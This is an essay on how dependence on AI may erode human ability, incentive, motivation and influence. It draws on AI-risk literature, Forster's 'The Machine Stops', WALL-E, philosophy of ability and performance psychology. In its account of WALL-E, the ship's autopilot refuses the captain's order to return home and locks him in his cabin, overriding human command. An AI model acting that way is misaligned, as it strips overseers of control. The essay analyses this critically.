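# Loss of ability and loss of motivation in societies that depend on AI

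## Two losses under one name

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), enfeeblement means that people become weaker in body, mind or will because machines do things for them. The worry is older than computers. E. M. Forster wrote a story about it in 1909, and the 2008 animated film WALL-E also depicts it. Researchers now list it among the large-scale dangers of AI. It can happen without any attack or malfunction, as people hand over one task after another, mostly for sensible reasons, until they cannot do without the help or no longer care to try.

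Being unable to do something and not caring to do it are different conditions, and the word enfeeblement covers both.

### One power grid, four explanations

Suppose an AI system runs the electricity grid of a large region. It forecasts demand, sets how much each power station generates and reroutes current when a line fails. A few dozen engineers still staff the control room. People used to do all of this work, and the hardest part was the black start, which means restarting the grid station by station after a total blackout. None of the engineers has practised one for a long time, and any of four quite different reasons could explain why.

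The staff may be unable to get the lights back on without the AI system, however hard they try. This is a loss of capacity. Capacity, or ability, is what a person or a society could do if it tried in earnest, with ordinary means and no AI. Ordinary means include manuals and colleagues, so an engineer who has to look up the switching sequence still has the capacity, but one who cannot follow the manual does not. Some of the older staff have forgotten the procedure, which is deskilling, the decline of a skill someone once had. Younger staff who arrived after the AI never learnt it. This is called never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine was there from the start.

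Alternatively, the engineers may still know how to restart the grid but have no reason to practise. The AI has not failed in a decade, the company pays nothing for hours in the simulator, and promotion goes to people who spend their time on other things. If the company paid them for those hours, or convinced them that a failure was likely, they would start practising again right away. This is a loss of incentive, in which people put in less effort because it is no longer rewarded and would put in more if it were.

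Now suppose the engineers know and accept that they have good reason to attend the drills. The manufacturer has reported a fault, several hospitals depend on the grid, and the company pays double for drills. The engineers still stay away, or they turn up and stop at the first awkward step. This is a loss of motivation, in which people make little effort even when they have good reason to try.

Finally, the engineers may be both able and eager. They have kept practicing in their own time and have repeatedly asked to take the controls, but the company's insurer forbids any human to operate them. They are disempowered, meaning that they have lost influence over outcomes, even though they are still able and willing to act.

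Motivation (will, drive) is the readiness to start a task and keep at it when there is reason to. It includes persistence, which is continuing with a task after it becomes hard. Everyday speech calls engineers "unmotivated" whether they see no reason to practise or do not care, but those who would return to the simulator for decent pay still have this readiness and lack only a reason to use it. Some engineers would practise without pay because they find the puzzle absorbing. This is intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, and it gives some protection when outside rewards disappear.

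These terms apply to societies as well as to people, but a society's condition is not simply the sum of its members' conditions. A country may need only a few hundred people who can restart its power grid. Most citizens have never been able to do this, and nobody considers them feeble. If those few hundred people retire without successors, the country loses a capacity even though the average citizen is as able as before. A society that only stops advancing, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, differs from all four cases because it may keep every skill, motive and power it has without adding to them.

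### How texts on AI risk use the word

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), gives an early definition of "human enfeeblement". The term covers scenarios in which AI systems, by helping people or interfering with them, leave them weaker in body or mind, for instance because machines have taken over most or all human labour. Critch and Krueger are concerned partly that weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations and so cause other disasters. They distinguish enfeeblement from economic displacement, a form of disempowerment in which people lose the bargaining power that came with being useful.

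The paper deals less well with loss of motivation. As a safeguard, it proposes agreed measures of cognitive ability (attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills) and continued records of physical health, all of which could miss such a loss. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what people do when trying their hardest, from typical performance, what they do on an ordinary day. People who take a numeracy test know they are being tested, and their scores usually lie nearer to the maximum. A population's scores could hold steady for years while its members stopped reading books, checking their bills or going to meetings. Attention span is the measure most closely related to motivation, because people who cannot concentrate rarely persist, but many people who can concentrate still do not make the effort. Health records might also register some of the change,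 since people who stop exercising become unfit, but they would not show whether those people had lost the ability to exercise or the motivation.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a process, whereas Critch and Krueger describe a condition. As society's problems become faster and more complex, people cede functions to AI out of convenience, and the only workable way to handle the resulting complications may be to cede more. This sets off a chain of further effects. The paper does not sort the steps by kind, but the definitions above make it possible to do so.

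| Link in the chain | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| People delegate nearly all intellectual work to AI, and eventually physical work too | A choice, and not yet a loss |
| They have few incentives to gain knowledge or cultivate skills | Will (loss of incentive) |
| They lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works | Ability (loss of capacity) |
| They depend completely on AI | Ability (they have no alternative left) |
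| Humanity is no longer in effective control | Influence (disempowerment) |

Motivation enters this chain at only one point, as incentive. People still care, but they respond sensibly to a world that no longer rewards learning, much as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued in *Human Compatible* (2019). The chain is only part of the explanation, because it implies that good enough reasons to study would keep people competent, which is false for engineers who have lost their drive.

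People give up control gradually while they are still competent, and the weakness that follows makes it hard to regain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, yet find it difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Engineers in that position have lost influence because they lost capacity, whereas the engineers facing the insurer's ban still have their capacity and have lost only influence.

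More recent texts have broadened the term more than they have clarified it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, partly because researchers use the same word for different risks and different words for the same one. Its category "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and who may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become "cognitively enfeebled". According to a longer note, if AI takes over creative and analytical work, people do less of it, and over time they think less critically and solve fewer problems alone. Enfeeblement here therefore means lost ability, but the same category also includes lost influence and the feeling of having lost it. The closest risk to a loss of incentive, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, is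 in another part of the taxonomy.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, adopted the same category, and its comments show how differently people can interpret it. One respondent imagines people delegating so much to two companies' tools that they think less well, while the companies' owners gain influence. Another suspects that the mechanism would be millions of interacting AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody can follow. The second outcome could occur without any decline in people's ability to think.

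*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook account, describes enfeeblement as a gradual erosion of human capabilities and agency through overdependence, in which people lose the skills, confidence and judgment they need to function independently. That list leaves out drive, though an optional note many pages earlier discusses a loss of purpose among people who are safe and comfortable but adrift. The note calls this "ikigai risks", from the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Loss of confidence is hard to classify as a loss of either ability or motivation, because someone who wrongly believes that a task is beyond them may never attempt it, and to an observer they would look as idle as someone who does not care. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), a study of students, has the same difficulty. It has a separate heading for "motivational disengagement",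 which fitted the accounts of 270 participants, and divides it into loss of initiative and doubt about one's own competence.

Other authors treat the will as a kind of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, divides human autonomy into authenticity, agency and competence, and counts self-regulation, which is close to persistence, as part of competence. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse, goes much further. Rousse argues that the greatest danger is disengagement, a state in which nothing much matters to people any more, rather than the loss of know-how that Russell describes. Rousse holds that caring about things consists of skills: being open to what calls for attention, putting a vague concern into words, making commitments without guarantees, and managing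 promises and requests with other people. These skills need practice, and an AI system that resolves every ambiguity and picks the best option removes the occasions for it.

If Rousse is right, a loss of drive is itself the loss of a capacity, and the line between the two losses is less sharp than the power-grid case suggests. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it is far from certain. Even if it is right, the two losses would still be distinct, because an engineer can know how to restart a grid without caring whether it restarts, or care without knowing how. But the explanation of the cause would change, since drive, like ability, would fade from disuse.

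Little technical research on AI has so far addressed either loss. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that, of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 dealt with threats to cognition or mental health and none dealt with deskilling. They did not search for papers on motivation.

### Why the difference matters

Loss of ability and loss of motivation have different causes. Ability fades when people stop practising, or never forms because they never had to practise. People make less effort when a machine's result is as good and costs less, because they lack an incentive. The cause of declining drive is less certain. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) draws on research into intrinsic motivation to offer one possible explanation: people stay interested in demanding work partly because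 they have mastered difficult things by their own effort, and they have fewer chances to do so when AI gives good results at the press of a key. An instant answer may also take away the satisfaction of closing a gap in one's own knowledge.

The two losses also have different signs, but common measurements mix them together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. Afterwards they solved fewer problems than people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up on more. On fractions they solved 57%, against 73% in the comparison group. An abandoned problem counts as unsolved, so part of that gap may come from lost motivation, and the solve rate alone is not enough to determine how much.

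A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when people choose a remedy. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, tracks the decline of human capability and offers a remedy suited to it. In the model, a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability. Such a rule would help engineers who have forgotten how to do a black start, and it would give a reason to practise to those who see none. Engineers who do not care would sit through the hours and probably learn little. Those whose insurer keeps them from the controls do not need practice, but they do need permission to operate them.

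After using AI in colonoscopies for about three months, doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. *The enrichment paradox* puts the fall at 21%. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a drop in clinicians' ability. But according to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the researchers who ran the study link it to an over-reliance that makes clinicians less motivated, focused and responsible. If the doctors have lost skill, the hospital should schedule practice without AI. If they have stopped looking carefully because they usually have AI to help, practice may change little, and the hospital would do better to check how carefully they look and reward those who are thorough.

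## What Forster's story and WALL-E show being lost

Two works of fiction picture a whole society in this condition. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) describes people who live alone in small underground rooms and depend on a worldwide apparatus called the Machine for air, food and company. In Andrew Stanton's 2008 Pixar film *WALL-E*, robots wait on the descendants of people who abandoned Earth for the Axiom, a cruise ship in space. The characters in both works grew up with the machines, so hardly any of them lose a skill during their own lifetime. Individually, they are mostly cases of never-skilling, but each society has lost a capacity it used to have.

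### Body, knowledge and will in "The Machine Stops"

Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, is about five feet tall and has no teeth or hair. The chair carries her across the room, buttons bring her food and clothing, and she totters when she has to walk. Other people are no stronger. A man boarding an air-ship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the instruction manual that everyone owns, and feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him. At home the floor would have lifted the book back to him, but here he leaves it on the ground. Disuse explains only part of this weakness, because the authorities also examine every newborn and kill those who seem likely to grow strong.

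The loss of knowledge is harder to see, because the Machine still has competent staff. Its designers died long ago and left full directions, and each of their successors mastered one part of them. The better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours', and nobody understands the whole Machine. This arrangement works as long as faults are small and local. When the music starts to go wrong, Vashti complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, the system that repairs everything else, and the committee promises to fix it. The committee later admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Near the end, people in Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

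Vashti has lost the readiness to deal with anything directly, though she is not lazy. She lectures, listens to other people's lectures, keeps up with a huge number of acquaintances and complains that she has no time. When her son Kuno asks her to visit him on the other side of the world, she opens her door, sees the tunnel outside, feels "the terrors of direct experience" and goes back in. The journey takes very little physical effort, since she can call a car with an armchair inside. She makes the trip soon afterwards, once her feeling for Kuno outweighs her fear, which suggests that she could have gone the first time. From the air-ship she looks at the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, finds that they give her no ideas, and covers the window each time.

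Some of this reluctance comes from a failure of imagination. When Kuno says he has found his own way to the surface, the phrase means nothing to his mother, and he has to repeat it. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads the story as a comment on people's shrinking capacity to picture a different reality and share it with others. This is a loss of both ability and motivation, because people can hardly want what they cannot imagine.

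A few details in Forster's story show that people lost the wish to go outside before they lost the means. The air-ships have a great many skylights because their builders lived at a time when people still wanted to look at things. An earlier civilisation tried to keep pace with the sun by racing aeroplanes westward, and after the attempt failed, people never again took a common interest in anything outside their own world. Much later, during the story itself, the Central Committee abolishes respirators, the breathing masks that people need on the surface. Educated people have long considered visits to the surface vulgar by then, so almost nobody misses the masks. Some lecturers object that they can no longer reach their subject matter, but then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from older lectures. Forster does not say when in this sequence people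 lost their overall understanding.

### Why Kuno's recovery saves nobody

In Forster's story, Kuno says of the Machine that "it has paralysed our bodies and our wills". In the same speech he complains that people built it to do their will and can no longer make it obey, which is a loss of influence. The narrator later adds that nobody understands the Machine any more, and this is the loss that leaves people helpless when it begins to fail.

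Kuno's recovery begins when he notices that people have lost their sense of space and decides to get his back. He walks up and down the railway platform outside his room until he is tired, and relearns to judge "near" and "far" by how quickly he can reach a place on foot. He does the same on every platform up to the highest, and his muscles develop. The walking also gives him time to think, and it occurs to him that the workmen who built the city must have had ventilation shafts. After many visits to the tunnels, he finds a gap in the tiles. He then exercises his arms every day until they ache, and builds up to hanging by his hands and holding a pillow at arm's length for many minutes. He climbs the shaft and jumps in the dark for a handle that may not be there.

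In this account motivation comes first and ability follows, but regained ability soon increases motivation too. Kuno says he might have been content with his walks, except that a man who has recovered the sense of space cannot rest. He was also born with some physical strength and somehow survived the inspection of infants, so his neighbours might not have got as far with the same exercises.

The Machine's repair equipment drags Kuno back underground and closes the hole. The Committee threatens to expel him to the surface, a punishment called Homelessness, which people believe is fatal. It had already refused to let him father a child because it did not want his type to continue. His mother, Vashti, concludes that he is mad. So nobody imitates him, and he could not have helped them much anyway, because a strong body and a strong will are not enough to repair a power station that nobody understands.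 Years later he recognises the signs that the Machine is stopping, but he can only warn Vashti, who laughs.

When the Machine fails, its inhabitants have every incentive to save themselves. They scream for respirators that no longer exist and fight around the bells to summon trains that cannot come. Vashti's door works on a simple hinge and still opens, but when she sees the crowd, she shuts it and sits down to wait. Her old aversion persists even when her life is in danger. She eventually gets out by accidentally striking the switch. She and Kuno die together after he tells her that people are living on the surface, hidden in the mist. Only these outsiders can still live without the Machine, and no one inside the city has regained that ability.

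### The passengers of the Axiom

In WALL-E, the captain of the Axiom announces the 700th anniversary of what was meant to be a five-year cruise. A row of portraits in his cabin shows each captain with a less human shape than the one before. He has only vestigial legs, and he tilts the back of his hovering chair forward to get his coffee because that is easier than reaching for it. When he is handed a printed manual, he misreads the word as a man's name and orders "Manuel" to relay instructions, until the autopilot opens the cover for him. He can read the words, but he has never handled a book.

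The passengers have also stopped noticing their surroundings. They travel in chairs with screens in front of their faces, and hardly anyone looks out at the stars. The captain is surprised to hear that the ship has a jogging track, and a passenger called John discovers that it has a swimming pool. The captain gets to do only one thing, the morning announcement, and he delivers it without enthusiasm to people who look as bored as he is. Then a probe brings back a plant, evidence that plants can grow on Earth again, which means the ship should go home. The prospect of returning makes him nervous, and when the plant goes missing, the screenplay describes him as "privately relieved".

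Stanton himself attributes the passengers' passivity to a lack of reasons to act. In CinemaBlend's interview *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, he describes people who have nothing left to do because everything has been worked out and technology has made it easy never to get up. He told the magazine WORLD that he was not commenting on obesity and had made the passengers "big babies" because nothing required them to grow up. This is a loss of incentive, and the film mostly supports his explanation, because its characters revive quickly once something catches their interest. John, for example, comes to life after another passenger, Mary, switches off his screen and points out of the window.

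The captain changes more slowly. WALL-E shakes his hand and leaves dirt on it, and the captain has the ship's computer analyse it. The computer calls it soil, or earth, and he asks it to define "Earth", then "sea", and is still asking about dancing after the autopilot has turned off his screen and wished him good night. He is crushed when he finally sees recordings of the real Earth, covered in rubbish. But the plant in his hands has started to wilt, so he waters it, reflects that it only needed someone to look after it, and decides that the ship must return to Earth. His first questions show the openness that Rousse counts among the skills of caring, because he had no practical reason to care about the dirt.

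The captain's new determination achieves little at first, because the autopilot refuses to turn the ship round. A secret order from 2110 requires the autopilots to take full control and never return to Earth, which the head of the company that owned the ships believed was beyond repair. The captain asks when the message was sent, works out that it is nearly 700 years old and argues that the living plant proves it wrong. The autopilot calls this irrelevant and locks him in his cabin. He is now willing to act and is reasoning soundly, but he has no power. The passengers lost control of the ship only about five years into the voyage, long before anyone became helpless, whereas in the chain of events that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, people lose control last.

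At the climax the captain tricks the autopilot with a picture of the plant, struggles out of his chair and switches the autopilot off by hand. The ship returns, and the passengers take their first unsteady steps on the ground. In another interview, Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’*, Stanton says he liked this because the change from infant to toddler could stand for humanity starting over. Drawings behind the closing credits then show people and robots rebuilding together. The people relearn a good deal, but we never see whether they could manage without the robots, so their capacity in the strict sense remains unknown.

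### What made recovery possible on the ship

Both Kuno and the captain want something before they are able to do it. Kuno resolves to recover his sense of space and then builds up his strength, and the captain decides to go home while he still cannot stand. The stories then diverge, chiefly because of the knowledge each society has kept. Vashti's Book lists which button to press, so it becomes worthless when the buttons stop working. The designers' full directions may still exist, but no one person has mastered them all. The captain starts out believing that farmers grew pizza, but he can find out more, because the Axiom's computer answers any question he thinks to ask and the manual explains the return journey step by step.

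The captain also has time to learn. The Axiom keeps its passengers fed and breathing, so they can be clumsy beginners for as long as they need. In Forster's story, people discover that they need their lost abilities just as the air and light are failing. If the Axiom's life support had failed on the day the captain first opened a book, the ship's library would have helped him little.

A character's position also affects what he can change. Kuno has no standing and embarrasses respectable people, while the captain holds an office that had been almost purely ceremonial but lets him change the ship's course once he decides to use it. The SF Encyclopedia's *WALL-E* entry describes him as a figurehead who learns to lead, though it also calls the humans incidental because the robots do most to defeat the autopilot.

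### What writers on AI risk take from the film

Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks, also discusses *WALL-E* in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses the film to argue that AI systems trained to be as helpful as possible could leave people enfeebled. He describes its humans as "too weak to walk" and wholly dependent on machines. They drink all their meals and change the colour of their clothes when a new one comes into fashion. To show that this future may be close, he points out that many people can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps and need their phone's contact list to call their families. He also cites a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate".

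These examples concern know-how rather than weak legs, and they do not establish that anyone has lost it. A survey from a single year cannot show a decline without an earlier figure for comparison, and plenty of people misspelt "separate" before spellcheckers existed. The film also gives a cause other than helpful machines for the passengers' physical condition. A recorded message attributes some "slight bone loss" to "micro-gravity" and recommends a few laps of the track. Stanton got the idea from an adviser to NASA who had told him about bone loss on long space flights. Idleness contributes too, but a reader who knows only the image of people in floating chairs could easily conclude that helpful machines did all the damage.

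Later writers who cite the film put more weight on dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it at the point in their chain where people depend completely on AI. Grey and Segerie compare their scenario to the film only loosely. They fear that people will lose the ability to recognise when an AI system's advice is inappropriate, and that a society might dismantle so much of what it needs to manage by itself that going back becomes practically impossible. The film fits these fears poorly, because the captain sees at once what is wrong with a centuries-old order and the passengers do go back. Forster's city is a closer match, since its people put up with stinking bath water and faulty music until they no longer notice.

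Stuart Russell, whom Rousse quotes, pictures humanity as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", which could also describe the Axiom. The film partly supports Rousse's view that disengagement is a worse danger than the loss of know-how that concerns Russell. In the early scenes, boredom holds the captain back more than ignorance does, and once he becomes curious, he starts to overcome his ignorance in a single evening. Writers who cite the film as an example of weakness or dependence usually leave out the boredom. They also tend to leave out the secret order, even though it means the autopilot would still have obstructed stronger and better-educated passengers.

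Fiction can separate conditions that usually occur together. Kuno has strength and drive but does not know how the Machine works, while the captain has drive and access to knowledge but no power. Real cases usually mix these conditions, and they are easier to understand after seeing each condition separately. But an author also chooses the outcome, and Forster was arguing a case. NYU's *The Machine Stops*, a short commentary, quotes his statement that he wrote the story as "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H. G. Wells". Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, treats it as an expression of its period's anxiety about rapid industrialisation and dependence on machines. Forster may still be right, but the collapse he imagined in 1909 does not make a real one any more likely.

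The same goes for the recovery in *WALL-E*. If caring is a skill that fades without practice, as Rousse argues, a man who has never had to care about anything should find it hard to begin, but the captain manages it in a night for the sake of the plot. Stanton told CinemaBlend that bone lost in space does not come back, yet his passengers walk. He first drew them as blobs of jelly and changed them when the idea became too bizarre. After a test screening, he felt that about half the audience expected the humans to die out after returning to Earth, and the studio added the drawings behind the credits to show that they survive.

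## How to tell "cannot" from "will not"

When the Machine fails, Vashti's door still opens, but she shuts it and sits down to wait. Whether she was unable or unwilling to leave depends on what it means to be able to do something, which philosophers have long disputed. Psychologists have mostly set that dispute aside and built practical tests, and researchers could use several of these on people who have relied on AI for years. This section starts with the philosophy because the tests are only as good as the idea of ability behind them.

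### Ability as what would happen if someone tried

The best-known account of ability, called the conditional analysis, holds that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) traces the idea back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as a power to act or not act as the will determines. On this account, an engineer can restart a power grid if her attempt would succeed. Capacity, in the sense used so far, also requires that the attempt be earnest and use ordinary means without AI.

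The conditional analysis works for most everyday cases but has trouble with bad luck. Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. By the conditional analysis she was unable to make the putt, yet nobody would say that she cannot make easy putts. One reply is to distinguish specific from general ability. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. In an office miles from any court, she has only the general ability. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that it describes specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment, and that she kept her general ability.

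Romy Jaster proposed a different fix in 2020. In simplified form, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This account suits the study of deskilling because skills usually fade gradually. An engineer whose restarts used to work nine times in ten and now work six times in ten has lost some of her ability, even if her next drill goes well.

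The engineers whose insurer keeps them from the controls still have the general ability to restart the grid, but they lack the specific ability. Abilities can also become narrower without disappearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tennis player who can serve only on a good court, with little wind and no distractions. Engineers who can restart a simulated grid on a quiet afternoon, but not a real one in a storm, are similarly limited, and anyone who judged them by a simulator drill would overestimate them.

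Knowing how to do something may outlast the ability to do it. A retired ski instructor who can no longer ski may still be able to teach. Philosophers disagree about whether he has kept the ability in some sense, but such knowledge is useful to a society either way. Retired engineers who could no longer work a night shift in the control room can still train their successors, and a country that has such people is better off than one that has only the manuals.

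### When a person cannot bring himself to try

Keith Lehrer raised a harder problem for the conditional analysis in 1968. In his example, a man has a pathological aversion to the small red sugar balls in a bowl of sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. The bowl is within reach and his arm works, so he would succeed if he chose to take one, and the conditional analysis counts him as able to take one. But he cannot choose to, and he is unable to touch them. Lehrer used the example to argue that a psychological obstacle can remove an ability just as a physical one can.

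Later philosophers tried to save the analysis by changing what comes after the "if". Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable. This does not help much, because the man's aversion prevents him from having the desire. In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues suggested that a person can do A if she would do A by trying to do some action that is practically available to her. That gives the right answer about the sweets only if choosing a sweet is not practically available to the man, and the proposal does not explain what makes an action available.

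Some people who cannot bring themselves to act have nothing wrong with them. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "volitional necessity" for a constraint that comes from a person's own deepest concerns. His example is Martin Luther, who reportedly declared that he could do no other. Luther had the strength and the knowledge to back down, but he cared too much to do it and did not want to become someone who could. Lehrer's man, by contrast, might gladly take a pill that removed his aversion. An engineer who cannot bring herself to go home while a hospital is without power is constrained in the same way as Luther, and few people would call that weakness. If people can lose the habit of caring, as Rousse fears, they would lose constraints of this kind too, and nobody should welcome it if the engineer became able to go home during the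 outage.

David Estlund separates will from ability more firmly. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011), he argues that a person who cannot muster the will to do something may still be able to do it. He imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the road because that is easier than wrapping it up and putting it out for collection. Bill wishes he had more willpower. Stopping would be easy for him in every other respect, but he cannot thoroughly will it. Estlund thinks this would be a silly excuse, and he sees no reason to change that verdict even if most people, or all people by nature, shared the weakness. He takes ability to mean, roughly, that a person would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up, so giving up is a failure of will that does not show she lacked the ability.

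In *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund, 2015), Estlund restates his conclusion that justice might require people to do things they cannot bring themselves to do. The political philosopher David Wiens disagrees and holds that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands. Part of their disagreement concerns the conditional analysis itself. According to *Rejoinder to Estlund* (Wiens, 2016), Estlund claims that the view he is attacking already assumes a broadly conditional account of ability. If it does, its defenders cannot easily call Bill unable, because nothing suggests that he would fail if he tried. If they give up the conditional account, they need another. Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails, but in a way that gives Estlund the materials for a different objection.

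Diagnosing enfeeblement requires this debate's distinction between willing something and doing it, but it does not require settling who is to blame. A society full of people like Bill would have dirty roadsides whether or not justice required them to do better. The distinction works well in ordinary cases because we can use it to identify what would have to change. If Bill came to want a clean roadside badly enough, he would have one tomorrow. An engineer who has forgotten the switching sequence and cannot follow the manual would be unable to get the lights back on, however much they wanted to.

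"Cannot" is hard to tell from "will not" when people cannot help failing to try. Under the conditional analysis, Bill and Lehrer's man are both able, yet most people would call Bill weak and Lehrer's man unable. The difference is probably how much incentive each would need to try. A fifty-dollar fine might be enough for Bill, while Lehrer's man might turn down a fortune. Philosophers also disagree about whether the power to will something is an ability, since that depends on whether willing is an action.

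It seems most practical to count every failure to try as a matter of motivation, even when people cannot help it, and then to ask how strong a reason they would need to overcome it. A modest reason is enough for people who have lost only an incentive. For Lehrer's man, at the other extreme, "will not" has become a kind of "cannot". Vashti is probably somewhere in between, because her feeling for her son once got her through the same door.

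### Watching people who know they are under observation

A tester can find out how much it would take to get someone to do a task by giving them a strong reason to try and seeing what happens. The simplest way to give them a reason is to watch them. The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests that employers use into measures of maximum performance and measures of typical performance. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this distinction to work itself. They compared how quickly and accurately supermarket cashiers processed groceries on ordinary shifts with how they did on a standard set of items when they knew that someone was measuring them. The two results were only weakly related, so a cashier who was fast in the test was often unremarkable on an ordinary day.

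Sackett and his colleagues proposed that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Under those conditions nearly everyone tries hard, so differences between people should mostly reflect ability. In practice, typical and maximum performance are ends of a scale, and testers can only say that one situation is closer to the maximum than another.

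Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested whether people try harder under these conditions. They asked 138 students to spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The task was dull, and eight other volunteers walked out. The students worked alone, on computers with games and an open internet connection. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched them openly for five minutes and left.

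| | Before the visit | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices entered per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Effort and output both rose while the experimenter was in the room, and the students' output was more closely related to their knowledge. Their scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated at 0.50 with their output during the visit, but only at 0.33 before it and 0.25 after it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is what the theory predicts, because differences in ability show up more clearly once everyone is trying.

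The last column of the table shows that after the visit the students clicked less and drifted away from the task more than at the start, yet entered prices about as fast as before. Klehe and Anderson found that output in this period depended on the efficiency of a student's search method as well as on effort. Someone who looked only at the output would have missed the drop in effort. AI can hide much more than a good search method can, since it may keep a team's output steady while the team's effort, skill or both decline. A test therefore has to record what people do as well as what they produce, and it has to take the AI away.

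Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found similar results in a setting somewhat like a workplace. They had 167 business students in Canada rate their classmates' teamwork over an ordinary term and during five days that were closer to maximum conditions. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it during the five days. The measures of ability and motivation were correlated at 0.44, which Klehe and Latham had expected because people are less likely to choose a course of action that they do not believe they can carry out.

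The usual gap between the two kinds of performance is less certain. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, a meta-analysis, estimated the correlation between them at 0.42, so a person's best performance is only a moderate guide to their typical performance. But Sackett complained in 2007 that few studies had measured both in the same way and at the same time, which makes the true figure hard to determine. Klehe and Latham also mention a laboratory experiment in which people did no better under maximum conditions than under typical ones.

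A hospital could use this method on the colonoscopy doctors who found fewer growths after months of working with AI. It could tell some of them that a senior colleague would review the recordings of their next few unaided examinations. If they then found as many growths as they did before they used AI, their skill would be intact and the earlier decline would have come from inattention. If their results did not improve, the hospital would have good reason to suspect a loss of skill.

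### Paying for right answers

A reward, like an observer, can help show whether someone cannot do a task or will not do it. School psychologists use rewards this way in what they call a "can't do/won't do" assessment. When a pupil scores badly on a short exercise, the psychologist gives a similar exercise and promises a small prize for beating the earlier score. A pupil whose score jumps could already do the work and needs a reason to do it, while one whose score stays low probably needs teaching. The assessment takes a few minutes and keeps schools from spending months teaching children what they already know.

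*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) used rewards to compare the United States and Shanghai. In the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, the United States had come 36th in mathematics and Shanghai had come first. PISA has no consequences for the pupils who sit it, and the researchers suspected that some of them were not trying very hard, though many people read the rankings as a measure of what pupils know.

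Researchers gave pupils 25 minutes to answer 25 questions from past PISA papers. Just before the test began, some pupils received an envelope containing 25 dollars, or a similar sum in Chinese currency, and learnt that the money was theirs but that they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. The others took the same test without a reward. Nobody knew about the money in advance, so it could affect only how hard pupils tried during the test, not how hard they had studied for it.

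According to Gneezy's registration of the trial (2018), the final sample was 447 pupils at two American schools and 656 at four schools in Shanghai. Without a reward, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai pupils 20.5. In the 2017 analysis, the reward raised the American score by about one and a half questions. It raised the Shanghai score by about a quarter of a question in a smaller sample of 280 pupils, which could easily have been chance. A ceiling on the scores does not seem to explain the difference, because the largest gain in Shanghai was at the school that was already the best.

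The reward seems to have made the American pupils think harder. Without it, they left more and more questions blank in the second half of the test, and the reward raised the share of those questions they answered by about 10 percentage points. They also got a larger share of their answers right, which would be unlikely if they had just started guessing. Boys gained more than girls.

Gneezy and colleagues then estimated that if the same effect carried over to PISA itself, the American score would rise by 22 to 24 points, moving the country from 36th place to about 19th. They warn that the effect might not carry over fully, and their schools were not a representative sample of either society. The jump in rank also makes the effect look larger than it was. The two groups of pupils were about ten questions apart, and the reward closed roughly a seventh of that gap, so effort during the test explains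 some of the difference but not most of it. In the published version, which is more careful on this point than the working paper, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) say only that their results "raise the possibility" that rankings reflect motivation as well as ability.

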